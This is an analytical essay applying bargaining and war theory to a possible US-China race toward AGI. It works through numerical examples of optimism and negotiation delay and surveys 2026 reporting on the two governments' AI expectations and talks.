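Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, make the same objection about war. They show that Fey and Ramsay's result depends on assuming that either country can secure peace alone and that the terms of peace do not depend on what the countries do during the crisis. If either assumption fails, enough optimism can lead to war. In one of their examples, war is worth 1/4 to each country, and the settlement gives one country 4/5 and the other 1/5. The country with 1/5 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can make it accept the settlement.

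Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which one country makes a final offer without knowing how strong the other is. To adapt it to AGI as an illustration, suppose the prize is worth 100 and racing would reduce each country's payoff by 10. B knows whether its programme is strong, with a 60% chance of beating A, or weak, with a 30% chance. A thinks the two are equally likely. A strong B will accept 50, and a weak B will accept 20. If A offers 50, B accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B refuses and A gets 30 from racing, so A averages 55. A therefore offers 20, and the talks fail if B is strong.

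A deal is still possible at these levels of optimism. A puts its own chance of winning at 55% and a strong B puts its own at 60%, so A needs 45 and B needs 50, which leaves 5 to spare. The talks fail because A is gambling that B is weak. Private information can therefore prevent a deal at levels of optimism that would allow one if each side knew what the other would accept.

Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models of this kind for allowing A only one offer. B's refusal reveals that it is strong, so A would then like to offer more. They argue that if the two governments could communicate directly, one would contact the other before fighting began. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A could always postpone the war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything, and B would face endless talks on terms it finds worse than war.

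They also doubt that rivals can learn about each other as easily as Alice and Bob do. In the dice game, only someone with a high number wants to play, but in a crisis a weak country may also act as though it wants to fight, hoping for concessions. B would therefore learn little from A's public confidence about AGI until A did something that a weaker state would not dare to copy.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) answered that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, whereas only one side has any in Slantchev and Tarar's model. They also analysed games in which either side can start a war. In one example, a new military technology has just appeared. Each country is equally likely to have an offensive version of it, only a defence against it, or neither, and knows only its own position. A peaceful settlement gives each country half the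 prize, and war costs each less than 1/15 of it. The table shows the first country's chance of winning and whether the two fight.

| First country has | Second has offensive version | Second has only a defence | Second has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive version | 50%, war | 30%, war | 90%, war |
| Only a defence | 70%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace |
| Neither | 10%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace |

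A country with only a defence has a 57% chance of beating an unknown opponent, so war looks better to it than a half share. Its own decision matters only when the opponent lacks the offensive version, because an opponent that has it will attack anyway. Against an opponent without it, the country's chance of winning is just 50%. Two countries with only a defence therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic. A country with the offensive version attacks an opponent that has neither the defence nor the offensive version, even though that opponent is not optimistic. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start one.

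The settlement in that example is fixed at half each, whereas A and B could vary their shares. Still, a joint project that offered every state the same terms could fail because of a single confident state.

### Same evidence, different conclusions

These exchanges are mostly about states with a common prior. A and B may not have one, since they have read the same published evidence and still disagree.

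Fey and Ramsay's 2007 article also covers countries that reason badly. Their result still holds when countries make some mistakes, such as ignoring unwelcome news, but not when the mistakes are worse. In one example, a country would know if a lucky scenario were true, yet it still treats that scenario as possible in each of two unlucky ones. It in effect counts the lucky scenario twice and gives itself a 60% chance of winning, while its opponent, which doesn't make this mistake, gives itself 57%.

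Fey and Ramsay prove that they can rewrite any game between error-prone countries with a common prior as a game between fully rational countries with different priors, and vice versa. Both versions lead to the same decisions, so they regard the choice between them as largely a matter of taste. They prefer the version with mistakes, because a difference in priors does not explain where the disagreement came from.

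This makes it less important whether differing priors are rational. The contract zone is empty whether A or B is reasoning imperfectly, as Fearon would say, or they started with different priors, as Yildiz would say. Both explanations fit the students who read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed very different awards.

Yildiz's defence of differing priors begins with Aumann, who recognised that some people "respect each other's opinions and nevertheless disagree heartily" about probabilities, and that this might count against the common prior. Traders also keep trading after new information arrives, which is hard to reconcile with the no-trade theorem. A defender of the common prior can reply that shared experience should lead rational people to agree, whatever they believed at first. Yildiz answers that the theorems behind this reply assume endless repetitions of an experiment and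 a known relationship between its results and the truth, and that real negotiations offer neither. For example, a litigant may know exactly how often a judge sides with defendants and still think that this plaintiff is special.

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner raises a related objection to Fearon, that experts with the same data disagree about what will happen. His paper *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) also criticizes economic habits of thought in international relations, including valuing prediction above explanation. Expert disagreement is easy to find, but it is not proof that people with the same information can disagree, because experts who have read the same report may also draw on different experience that they cannot easily put into words.

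### An event without a track record

The common prior assumption is especially hard to defend for AGI, because states have no record of past races to AGI from which to calculate how often the early leader wins or how long the last stretch takes. They have to reason from cases they consider similar, and similarity is a matter of judgement. A might think of the atomic bomb, which a determined government built in a few years, while B might think of fusion power, which researchers have been pursuing since the 1950s.

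A and B can agree on some of the evidence, such as test scores and the cost of computing, because it is published often, but they may still disagree about what it implies. Suppose A sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years and B sees a 20% chance. A new model then does very well on a hard test. If both think this result is four times as likely with AGI arriving in that period as without, A moves to 80% and B to 50%. Three such results in all would take them to 98% and 94%.

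But B might think that models would pass such tests whether or not AGI is near. B then stays at 20% after the first result while A moves to 80%, so the same evidence doubles the gap between them. Yildiz cites work with Acemoglu and Chernozhukov (2007), which found that agreement through learning is fragile because a slight change in what people assume about the link between evidence and truth can make their beliefs diverge.

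Private information surely also plays a part, since laboratories keep many of their results secret. Two real governments would probably disagree for both reasons.

### Would informed states choose restraint?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from the assumption that states are rational and well informed. They discuss artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the assumptions an advocate of racing must make, that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, the race itself threatens survival. A rival might attack rather than lose, the winner might lose control of a system more powerful than any army, and whoever did control it could overwhelm a democracy's checks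 and balances.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game described earlier. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice for any state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back, so even modest verification might be enough to sustain restraint.

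Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest when both states accept its premises. A more sceptical state, B, may see neither a decisive advantage nor a comparable danger in AGI. In their terms, B has not "woken up" to the technology, even though it has the same information as A. They also grant that a rival has less reason to attack if it expects to win the race. Optimism could therefore prevent an attack while also sustaining the race.

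Rational states can also disagree about how large the dangers are. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers China building the system as bad as losing control of its own. If it cares only about survival, it builds the system, but it would hold back if it put the chance of losing control at 25%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability and acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard control would be. Two governments could read the same safety research, and one could put the chance of losing control above 20% while the other put it below.

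### Testing where a disagreement comes from

A and B can learn something about why they disagree by sharing evidence and seeing whether their estimates converge. They would first agree on a definition of AGI and write down their estimates of the odds, the size of the gains and the date. Each would then show its evidence to the other, or to a trusted panel that reports only its conclusions, and both would estimate again. The gap should close if it came from private information but remain if it came from different priors, in which case further disclosure will not help.

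Disclosure can help even if it only narrows the disagreement. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and racing costs of 10 each, no split worked when A and B rated their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%. If disclosure lowers those estimates to 60% and 50%, they need shares of only 50 and 40, so a deal is possible even though they still disagree.

Such a test can mislead, because a gap may persist when one side has held back its best evidence, as Japan did, or when officials are repeating estimates they do not believe. Yildiz expects negotiators to cultivate a reputation for firm optimism, since it gets them better terms. A small bet would help expose insincere estimates. A state that claims a 60% chance of winning should be willing to bet on itself at even odds, and reluctance would suggest a bluff. The bet has to come after the disclosure, because before it B might refuse a fair-looking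 bet only out of fear that A knows more.

If A and B still disagree after honest disclosure, they can wait for more evidence, preferably after agreeing on what would count as evidence. B could say in advance which results would persuade it that AGI is near, and A could say which would persuade it of the opposite. If they cannot agree on that, new evidence may widen their disagreement. They could still make a bet, because a bet does not require either to change its mind.

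## What the United States, China and other states expect from AGI

The hypothetical States A and B hold beliefs in exact numbers, but real governments are vaguer. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published an estimate of its chance of building AGI first, the value of the gains or when they will arrive. Outsiders have to infer these from official documents, leaders' remarks and spending. AI companies' forecasts are more precise, but they may be intended for investors, and the companies' governments may not believe them.

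The word "superintelligence" is a poor guide to what American officials believe, because they may use it without predicting machines that outthink people. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that China's leader had also agreed to the term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, has used it for any system that might take part in a military decision.

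### When AGI would arrive

The clearest dates come from American developers. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for an AI in 2028 that builds its own successor without human help. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Neither date is for AGI itself, but both men expect progress to become very fast once AI can do AI research, because each generation of models will speed up work on the next. American officials do not seem to have endorsed either date.

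China's most authoritative statement on AGI is its 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026. In a passage that Qian quotes, the government says it will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and promote AI agents, robots and industry-specific models. The passage gives no date for AGI, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, China's top leaders used the term in 2023, and a party newspaper then explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task. Qian argues that this reading no longer works, because the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. That is a reasonable inference about the word, but it doesn't show that China expects AGI soon, since a government can explore something that it expects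 to take decades.

Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to take longer than American companies predict because they think a system cannot reach human-level intelligence from text and code alone. In their view, it must also act in the physical world, through a robot or another machine, and learn from the results. Robots take time to build and can only gather experience at the speed of real events, so this path is slower than one in which software improves software. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes three stages: AI first interacts with people through language, then with virtual environments, and finally with the physical world. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a version of this view, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

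### Whether China is racing

A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably concentrate money and chips on it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate over whether China was doing so. One side pointed to the ambitions of Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, had said "Our destination is AGI", and both the premier and Xi Jinping had met him within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, had called it a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers.

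Chinese officials' spending gave reason to doubt that they expected AGI soon. The industry ministry had made AGI a funding priority, but it grouped AGI with the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects it described called for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips. American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. Export controls explain part of that difference, though perhaps not all of it. China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across many small sites. ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptics had the better case and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

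Later accounts mostly agree. Qian describes Beijing in 2026 as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is coming within years. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* portrays Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Official policy also favors adoption and physical products. The "AI Plus" initiative supports using AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the government has made robots and other embodied AI a target industry. Qian suspects that officials want robots largely because China's workforce will shrink.

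The two countries' investments differ enormously in scale.

| Commitment | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, AI spending announced for 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion |
| Bank of China, support for the AI industry over five years from 2025 | $140 billion | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI infrastructure over three years from 2025 | $52 billion | $17.5 billion |

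The American figures come from Brookings and the Chinese ones from ChinaTalk. They are rough evidence of what people in each country expect from AGI. The two Chinese programmes are only part of the country's spending, and the Bank of China's money also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. American companies can raise far more capital and buy better chips, so they would spend more even if expectations in both countries were identical. The American money is also private, so it reflects what company boards expect, and a government may be happy to let them take the risk.

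Official language may also make China look less interested in AGI than its laboratories are. Qian gives two examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that one of its systems had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. American developers would call both results early progress towards AI that improves itself. Neither Chinese organisation described its work that way, and both had good commercial or scientific reasons to do it whatever they thought about AGI. If AGI comes from automating software development, China could get close to it without its government deciding to race.

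### How much AGI would be worth

Economists disagree about the size of the gains by a factor of hundreds or more. Near the low end is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the economy, businesses would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within the decade, and costs on those tasks would fall by about 14%:

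0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

or a little under two thirds of one per cent.

The highest forecasts are of explosive growth. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. An economy growing at 30% a year would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3%.

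Raising Acemoglu's inputs does not produce explosive growth. Even if businesses used AI for every task in the economy, a 14% saving on each would raise productivity by only about 14%, and only once. Explosive growth requires a feedback loop. If AI can replace workers in general, an economy can spend part of its output on more AI, which produces more output, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it unwarranted, partly because regulation or some task that AI cannot do might slow growth.

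The two estimates therefore concern different technologies. Acemoglu asked what AI of roughly the current kind would do in ten years, and the growth theorists asked what would happen if AI could do almost all work. A government that accepted both answers would value AGI very highly but expect modest gains until it arrived. It would disagree with a more optimistic government only about when AGI will arrive.

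No American or Chinese official source gives a figure for the gains from AGI, but the British government has published one for AI. Launching its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that full adoption could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, this would make the economy about 16% more productive. That is about 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but far less than explosive growth would bring. In talks on a joint project, a middle power like Britain that expects a 16% gain from adopting AI, wherever the AI comes from, may have more reason to bargain for access than for a share in a race it could hardly win.

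Chinese company leaders disagree about how large the gains from AGI would be. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that AGI would create the largest industry in the world, because it will be able to do more than 80% of what people can do and wages make up half of the world's GDP. Wu was committing Alibaba to more than $50 billion of spending at the time and had a strong reason to sound optimistic. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave AGI to the Americans, who in Ren's view pursue it to answer philosophical questions about human existence. The government's plans are closer to Ren's view, although a government that supports using AI in factories may also believe in AGI.

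### Who would win

American officials say that the United States is ahead. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent also noted that China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own, and judged it "probably many years behind". That remark was about chips, which are only one ingredient of AGI. Bessent was also defending the administration's export policy, and so had a reason to make it look effective.

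Chinese leaders make no comparable claim in public. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". He may be sincere, or he may want to avoid alarming the Americans. Brookings expects Chinese developers to keep trailing American ones in computing power for the foreseeable future. If Chinese officials privately agree, the two governments may not have the conflicting expectations that can make bargaining fail, because a lead that both sides recognise leaves room for a deal.

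The Chinese theory of AGI complicates this, since it makes chips less important. If AGI requires experience in the physical world, a country that can build robots cheaply and deploy many of them has an advantage. Qian points out that each country's theory favours what it already has. The United States has chips and expects AGI to come from computation, while China has factories and expects it to come from robots. Similarly, the students in the lawsuit experiments found the evidence for their own side more convincing.

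Both countries could then expect to win without contradicting each other, because they would be predicting the winners of different races. Suppose that each is certain to win its own race, that the United States values software AGI at 100 and robotic AGI at 20, and that China values robotic AGI at 100 and software AGI at 20. Racing reduces each country's payoff by 10, so each expects 90 from racing. Both would refuse a half share of both technologies, which is worth only 60 to each. But if they agreed that the United States would get software AGI and China would get robotic AGI, each would have something it valued at 100.

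The field probably does not divide so neatly. Chinese companies are working hard on AI that writes code, and American ones are building robots. A government that gave up one technology would also have to be confident that its rival's theory was wrong, and few would risk their security on that.

### Two optimists, or a believer and a sceptic

If both governments overrate their chances, exchanging evidence or making a bet might help. If one government expects much more from AGI than the other, a cash payment to the sceptic is more likely to work, as the earlier buyout example showed.

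The public evidence suggests, with some qualifications, that the United States expects larger and earlier gains from AGI than China does. The Americans who expect large gains soon are mostly company executives, and their government's stated aim is to stay ahead of China, which it could want even if it expected little from AGI. China's government acts as if it is sceptical or undecided, but people who also expect large gains soon run some of its laboratories. There is less evidence about how each country rates its own chances. Americans express confidence publicly, but without some sign of what Chinese leaders think of their own chances, nobody can tell whether the two estimates add up to more than 100%.

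China appears sceptical about AGI, so it would settle for smaller concessions, unless its leaders take the military side of AI more seriously than the economic side. There are signs that they might. When the Bank of China launched its AI programme, its chairman called large models a "strategic pillar for ensuring national security".

Persuading the sceptic could also make agreement harder. In the earlier buyout example, State A values the prize at 200 and State B values it at 50. If A's experts convince B that AGI is worth 200, B's minimum share rises from 40% to 55%. The two states' minimum shares then total 120% instead of 105%, which puts a proportional split further out of reach. The buyout that was possible before also fails, because B now expects 110 from racing and A will still pay no more than 70. No simple deal is left, even if B's new estimate is correct.

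The American policy analyst Dean Ball said in December 2025, in remarks that Qian quotes, that he was relieved China did not seem convinced of AGI, but worried about what it might do if it became convinced late, when catching up would be harder. An American official who wants a deal may therefore not want to begin by explaining how valuable AGI will be. Beginning with the dangers might be safer, because a state that expects racing to harm it will accept less in a deal.

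### What the two governments are discussing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names the leads as Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, both of whom mainly handle economic policy.

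Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz reported that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence. Both versions otherwise give the same remit, which is to discuss risks and benefits and to meet again in November.

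It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as upcoming and noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. It may have been held without publicity, postponed or made part of the presidents' own meeting.

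That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, besides the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, Trump told an American broadcaster that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what these would be. The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreed guardrails. It says that Xi called for more coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

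The two presidents were further apart on global AI rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the summit, the United States had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved. The United States is trying to make the race safer and still win it, since it agreed to an alert channel while restricting China's chips.

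The two governments are not negotiating a division of AGI gains in these talks. The dialogue's remit includes "benefits", but neither government has publicly proposed sharing revenue, access to models or control of an AGI project. The talks could still affect a later negotiation by changing what each side believes. The former American officials in Chow's report value the talks partly because they could reveal how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials presumably know this and will be careful about what they reveal.

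Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. They are used to bargaining over sums that both sides can count, but the gains from AGI are harder to estimate.

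## When optimism delays a deal and when it does not

The formulas used so far allow for only one decision, but real negotiators usually get another chance. Either government can turn down this year's offer because it expects a better one next year. In models of this kind of bargaining, optimism sometimes delays a deal for years and sometimes has no effect on its timing, depending on how long the optimism will last and what the parties expect to happen in the meantime.

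### Bargaining by repeated offers

The standard model comes from Stahl (1972) and Rubinstein (1982). Two parties want to divide a prize. In each round one proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they go on to another round, and the prize is worth less. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of its value that the prize keeps from one round to the next, so with δ = 0.95 a prize of 100 is worth 95 a round later. Stahl and Rubinstein assumed that both parties know the rules for who proposes when. The parties agree in the first round, because each can work out what the other would get by waiting.

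The party that makes the offer has an advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and waiting for the next round is worth 45 to A and 40 to B. If A makes the offer, it can give B 40, which B has no reason to refuse, and keep 60. A gets 15 more than it would expect from waiting, while B gets nothing extra. A party's bargaining power in this model is therefore its chance of making the next offer.

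In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz extended the model to parties who disagree about those chances. If A puts its chance of making the next offer at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, their optimism is 0.3, as it was in the race. In the later review, Yildiz treats the chance of proposing as a stand-in for real strength, meaning the share of the gains from settling now that a party could insist on. A state's strength might come from chips, allies or a better model.

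To sign today, each party must get at least what it expects from waiting. Call the prize 1, and let S be the sum of what the two parties expect to get if they go on to the next round. Yildiz calls S the perceived size of the pie. It equals 1 when the parties share the same beliefs, and it can be more than 1 when they are optimistic. Discounted by one round, their minimum demands add up to δS, so they cannot agree today if

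δS > 1

This resembles the condition for a lawsuit or a race, except that S now depends on what the parties expect to happen later, including whether they will be able to agree then.

### Why lasting optimism can bring an early deal

In an extreme example from Yildiz, each party is certain that it will make every future offer. The prize starts at 100 and loses 40% of its value each round (δ = 0.6). If the parties haven't agreed by the end of the last round, both get nothing, so whoever makes the last offer can take everything that is left.

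| Rounds still to come | What each expects from waiting | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 | No deal |
| 2 | 36 | 72 | Deal |
| 3 | 38.4 | 76.8 | Deal |

With one round to come, each party expects to take the whole prize of 100 in the next round. That is worth 60 today, and no split can give both parties 60, so they do not settle. With two rounds to come, each can see that they will fail to agree in the next round, so it would have to wait two rounds for its 100. That is worth only 36 today, so they settle. With three rounds to come, each expects to make the next offer but knows that the other will hold out for 36. The most it can hope to keep is 64, which is worth 38.4 today, so they settle again, even though both are as optimistic as possible.

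The same thing happens in longer negotiations. If the parties would agree in some round, the advantage of making the offer in that round is 1 − δS, where S is what they expect from the round after it. Writing y for their optimism, their combined expectations at the start of the round are

S(this round) = 1 + y × [1 − δS(next round)]

Suppose S for the next round is at least 1, as it will be if the parties stay optimistic. The advantage of making the offer is then at most 1 − δ, or 5 out of 100 when δ is 0.95. With two parties y cannot exceed 1, so S for this round is at most 2 − δ. Discounted by one more round, it is at most δ(2 − δ), which is always less than 1. The parties would therefore also agree in the previous round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

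A party that faces a stubborn opponent gains little from making the offer, so overconfidence about who will make it hardly matters. If A and B keep their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 indefinitely, with δ at 0.95 and no final round, waiting is worth about 52 to A and 44 to B. That leaves about 4 for whoever makes the first offer, and they agree at once.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The parties stay optimistic for long enough. At δ = 0.95, the next 15 rounds are enough.
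- Events do not change their minds. Who is stronger in one round tells neither party anything about later rounds.
- Each knows what the other believes.
- They can divide the prize in any proportion. Yildiz found that a version of the result survives without this condition if optimism stays high enough.
- Neither expects to walk away and collect a prize on its own.

Optimism can also fade without causing delay, as long as it falls by no more than (1 − δ)/δ per round, or about 5 percentage points when δ is 0.95. Delay becomes possible when the parties foresee a sharper fall.

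The condition that the states know each other's beliefs also matters. Yildiz shows that without it, A may offer too little and B may refuse, as in the earlier example where A gambled that B was weak.

### Waiting for a deadline

A deadline brings back delay because it makes the last round far more valuable than the others. In that round, the party that receives the offer must accept it or get nothing, so the party that makes the offer can take the whole prize. A party that is optimistic about making the last offer is therefore optimistic about getting the whole prize.

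With k rounds to go before the last one, each party can expect at least its own odds multiplied by δᵏ. Yildiz reports a result, from work with Alp Simsek, that the parties wait for the last round if

y > (1 − δᵏ) / δᵏ

The right-hand side is the value lost by waiting, as a fraction of the value that will be left. For five rounds at δ = 0.95 it is 0.292, just under A and B's optimism of 0.3. The table applies the condition to A and B as an illustration.

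| Rounds until the last one | Waiting is worth to A | Waiting is worth to B | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 57.0 | 123.5 | Wait |
| 3 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 111.5 | Wait |
| 5 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 100.6 | Wait |
| 6 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 95.6 | Settle now |

Five rounds from the end, A's and B's demands add up to more than the prize, by less than 1. They cannot close that gap, so they wait until the last round and lose 23% of the prize. If they had started bargaining one round earlier, they would have settled immediately.

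Both parties know from the start that they will wait and how much they will lose by waiting. Even by their own optimistic beliefs, they would do better to agree on a bet in which they wait a single round and then give everything to whichever of them turns out to be stronger. A would value this bet at 66.5 and B at 57, well above what they expect from waiting five rounds.

*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) gives an example of a deal delayed until just before a deadline. On 31 July 2011, congressional leaders agreed to raise the limit on US government debt, and the law passed on 2 August, one day before the Treasury would have defaulted. Elections also seem to delay deals. The paper cites a finding by the political scientist David Mayhew that, between 1947 and 1990, Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential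 election than in the two years after. In late 1999, House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts with President Clinton because they hoped to win back the presidency. They did, and passed a large tax cut in 2001.

Simsek and Yildiz explain delay before an election by how long bargaining power lasts after it. A deadline cannot explain the delay, because the parties can keep negotiating after the vote. Before the vote, a scandal or a crisis can shift power from one party to the other. Afterwards the winner will stay strong for years, and any deal will reflect that strength. Suppose each party expects to hold three quarters of the power after the vote. If waiting shrinks the prize by less than a third, each expects to gain more than half of today's prize by waiting, so no split will satisfy both until after the vote.

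Simsek and Yildiz (2009), in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines*, found that parties have less incentive to delay a deal when the date of the deadline is less certain. If bargaining power also changes from moment to moment, any uncertainty about the date removes the delay once the parties can make offers frequently. They point out that mediators often impose firm deadlines to speed up negotiations, but that these may slow them down, so a vaguer deadline might work better.

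Suppose that instead of having a last round five rounds away, the talks between A and B have a 20% chance of collapsing after each round, which also gives them five rounds on average. If the talks collapse, both states get nothing. Waiting is now worth only 43 to A and 37 to B, because neither can count on reaching a decisive round in which it will get its way. They therefore settle at once, with about 20 to spare.

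### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimists may also wait because they expect to be proved right. If A and B each believe they are stronger, each expects coming events to show this and lead the other to accept less. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, compares this to buying a used car from a friend. The buyer may let the friend look for other buyers first, to lower the friend's expectations.

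In the formal model, each party begins as though it had already watched some number of earlier rounds, n, and updates its beliefs as it sees who makes each new offer. If n is large, new evidence hardly changes those beliefs. Yildiz proves that the parties will reach a deal on a date that both can work out at the beginning. They cannot reach one sooner, because the terms will depend on events that they predict differently.

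Suppose A and B have their usual odds and the prize loses 1% of its value each round. A reasons as if it had seen ten rounds and been stronger in seven, while B reasons as if A had been stronger in only four. In the model, they wait five rounds and lose about 5% of the prize. If each had started with the equivalent of 40 rounds of experience and the same odds, they would have settled immediately, because neither could hope to change the other's mind soon.

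In the example with ten rounds, A and B are still optimistic by 20 percentage points when they settle. They stop waiting because they learn less from each round than from the one before, and eventually the hope of persuading the other side is no longer worth losing another 1% of the prize. In the corrected version of the theorem, Yildiz shows that they settle when the fall in optimism per round is between one and two times (1 − δ)/δ. Yildiz calculates that such waiting can waste about 17% of the prize.

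Patience makes the delay longer. A party that loses little by waiting can let the evidence build up, so two patient governments may take longer to agree than two impatient ones.

Sometimes the two sides learn from the fact that nothing has happened. Yildiz's review describes a model by John Thanassoulis (2010) in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If one turned up, competition would give the seller the whole gain. Each day that nobody appears, both become less confident that anyone will, and a disagreement that was too wide for a deal can narrow until they agree. However, a seller who is nearly certain that a second buyer exists may learn so slowly that the first buyer gives in straight away.

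The best-known test of the learning theory uses lawsuits. Yasutora Watanabe (2006) studied medical malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999, using a model in which patients and doctors start out optimistic and receive evidence at random times. Without any learning, the parties in this model either settle on the first day or go to court. With learning, they may settle after a delay, as many real litigants do. Yildiz reports these estimates:

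| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patient's initial belief that the patient would win | 96% |
| Doctor's initial belief that the patient would win | 30% |
| How often the patient would actually win | 50% |
| Average delay from filing to settlement, in the data | 7.4 quarters |
| Average delay from filing to settlement, in the model | 6.6 quarters |

The estimates imply optimism of about 66 percentage points, more than twice as much as A and B have. They also imply that patients were much further from the truth than doctors. But Watanabe chose the beliefs in the table to make the model fit the settlements and delays, and did not ask anyone what they believed, so the good fit does not show that patients were 96% confident. Litigants who hide information from each other can also take a long time to settle.

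Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang later estimated patients' and doctors' beliefs from 6,405 Florida malpractice cases between 1984 and 1999. They found that unrealistic expectations make a settlement before trial less likely (Rice University, *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?*, 2019). Merlo and Tang (2019) also found that when injuries are more severe, patients are more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic, and the two sides' combined optimism is lower. Higher stakes therefore need not widen the gap between the parties' expectations, at least when the facts that raise the stakes also weaken one side's case.

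### Three or more states

Persistent optimism can delay a deal when more than two parties must agree. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extends Yildiz's model to larger negotiations in which every party has a veto. Optimism is highest when every party is certain of making the next offer, and this maximum is 1 with two parties and 2 with three. Ali shows that delay is possible, however many rounds remain, when δ times optimism is greater than 1.

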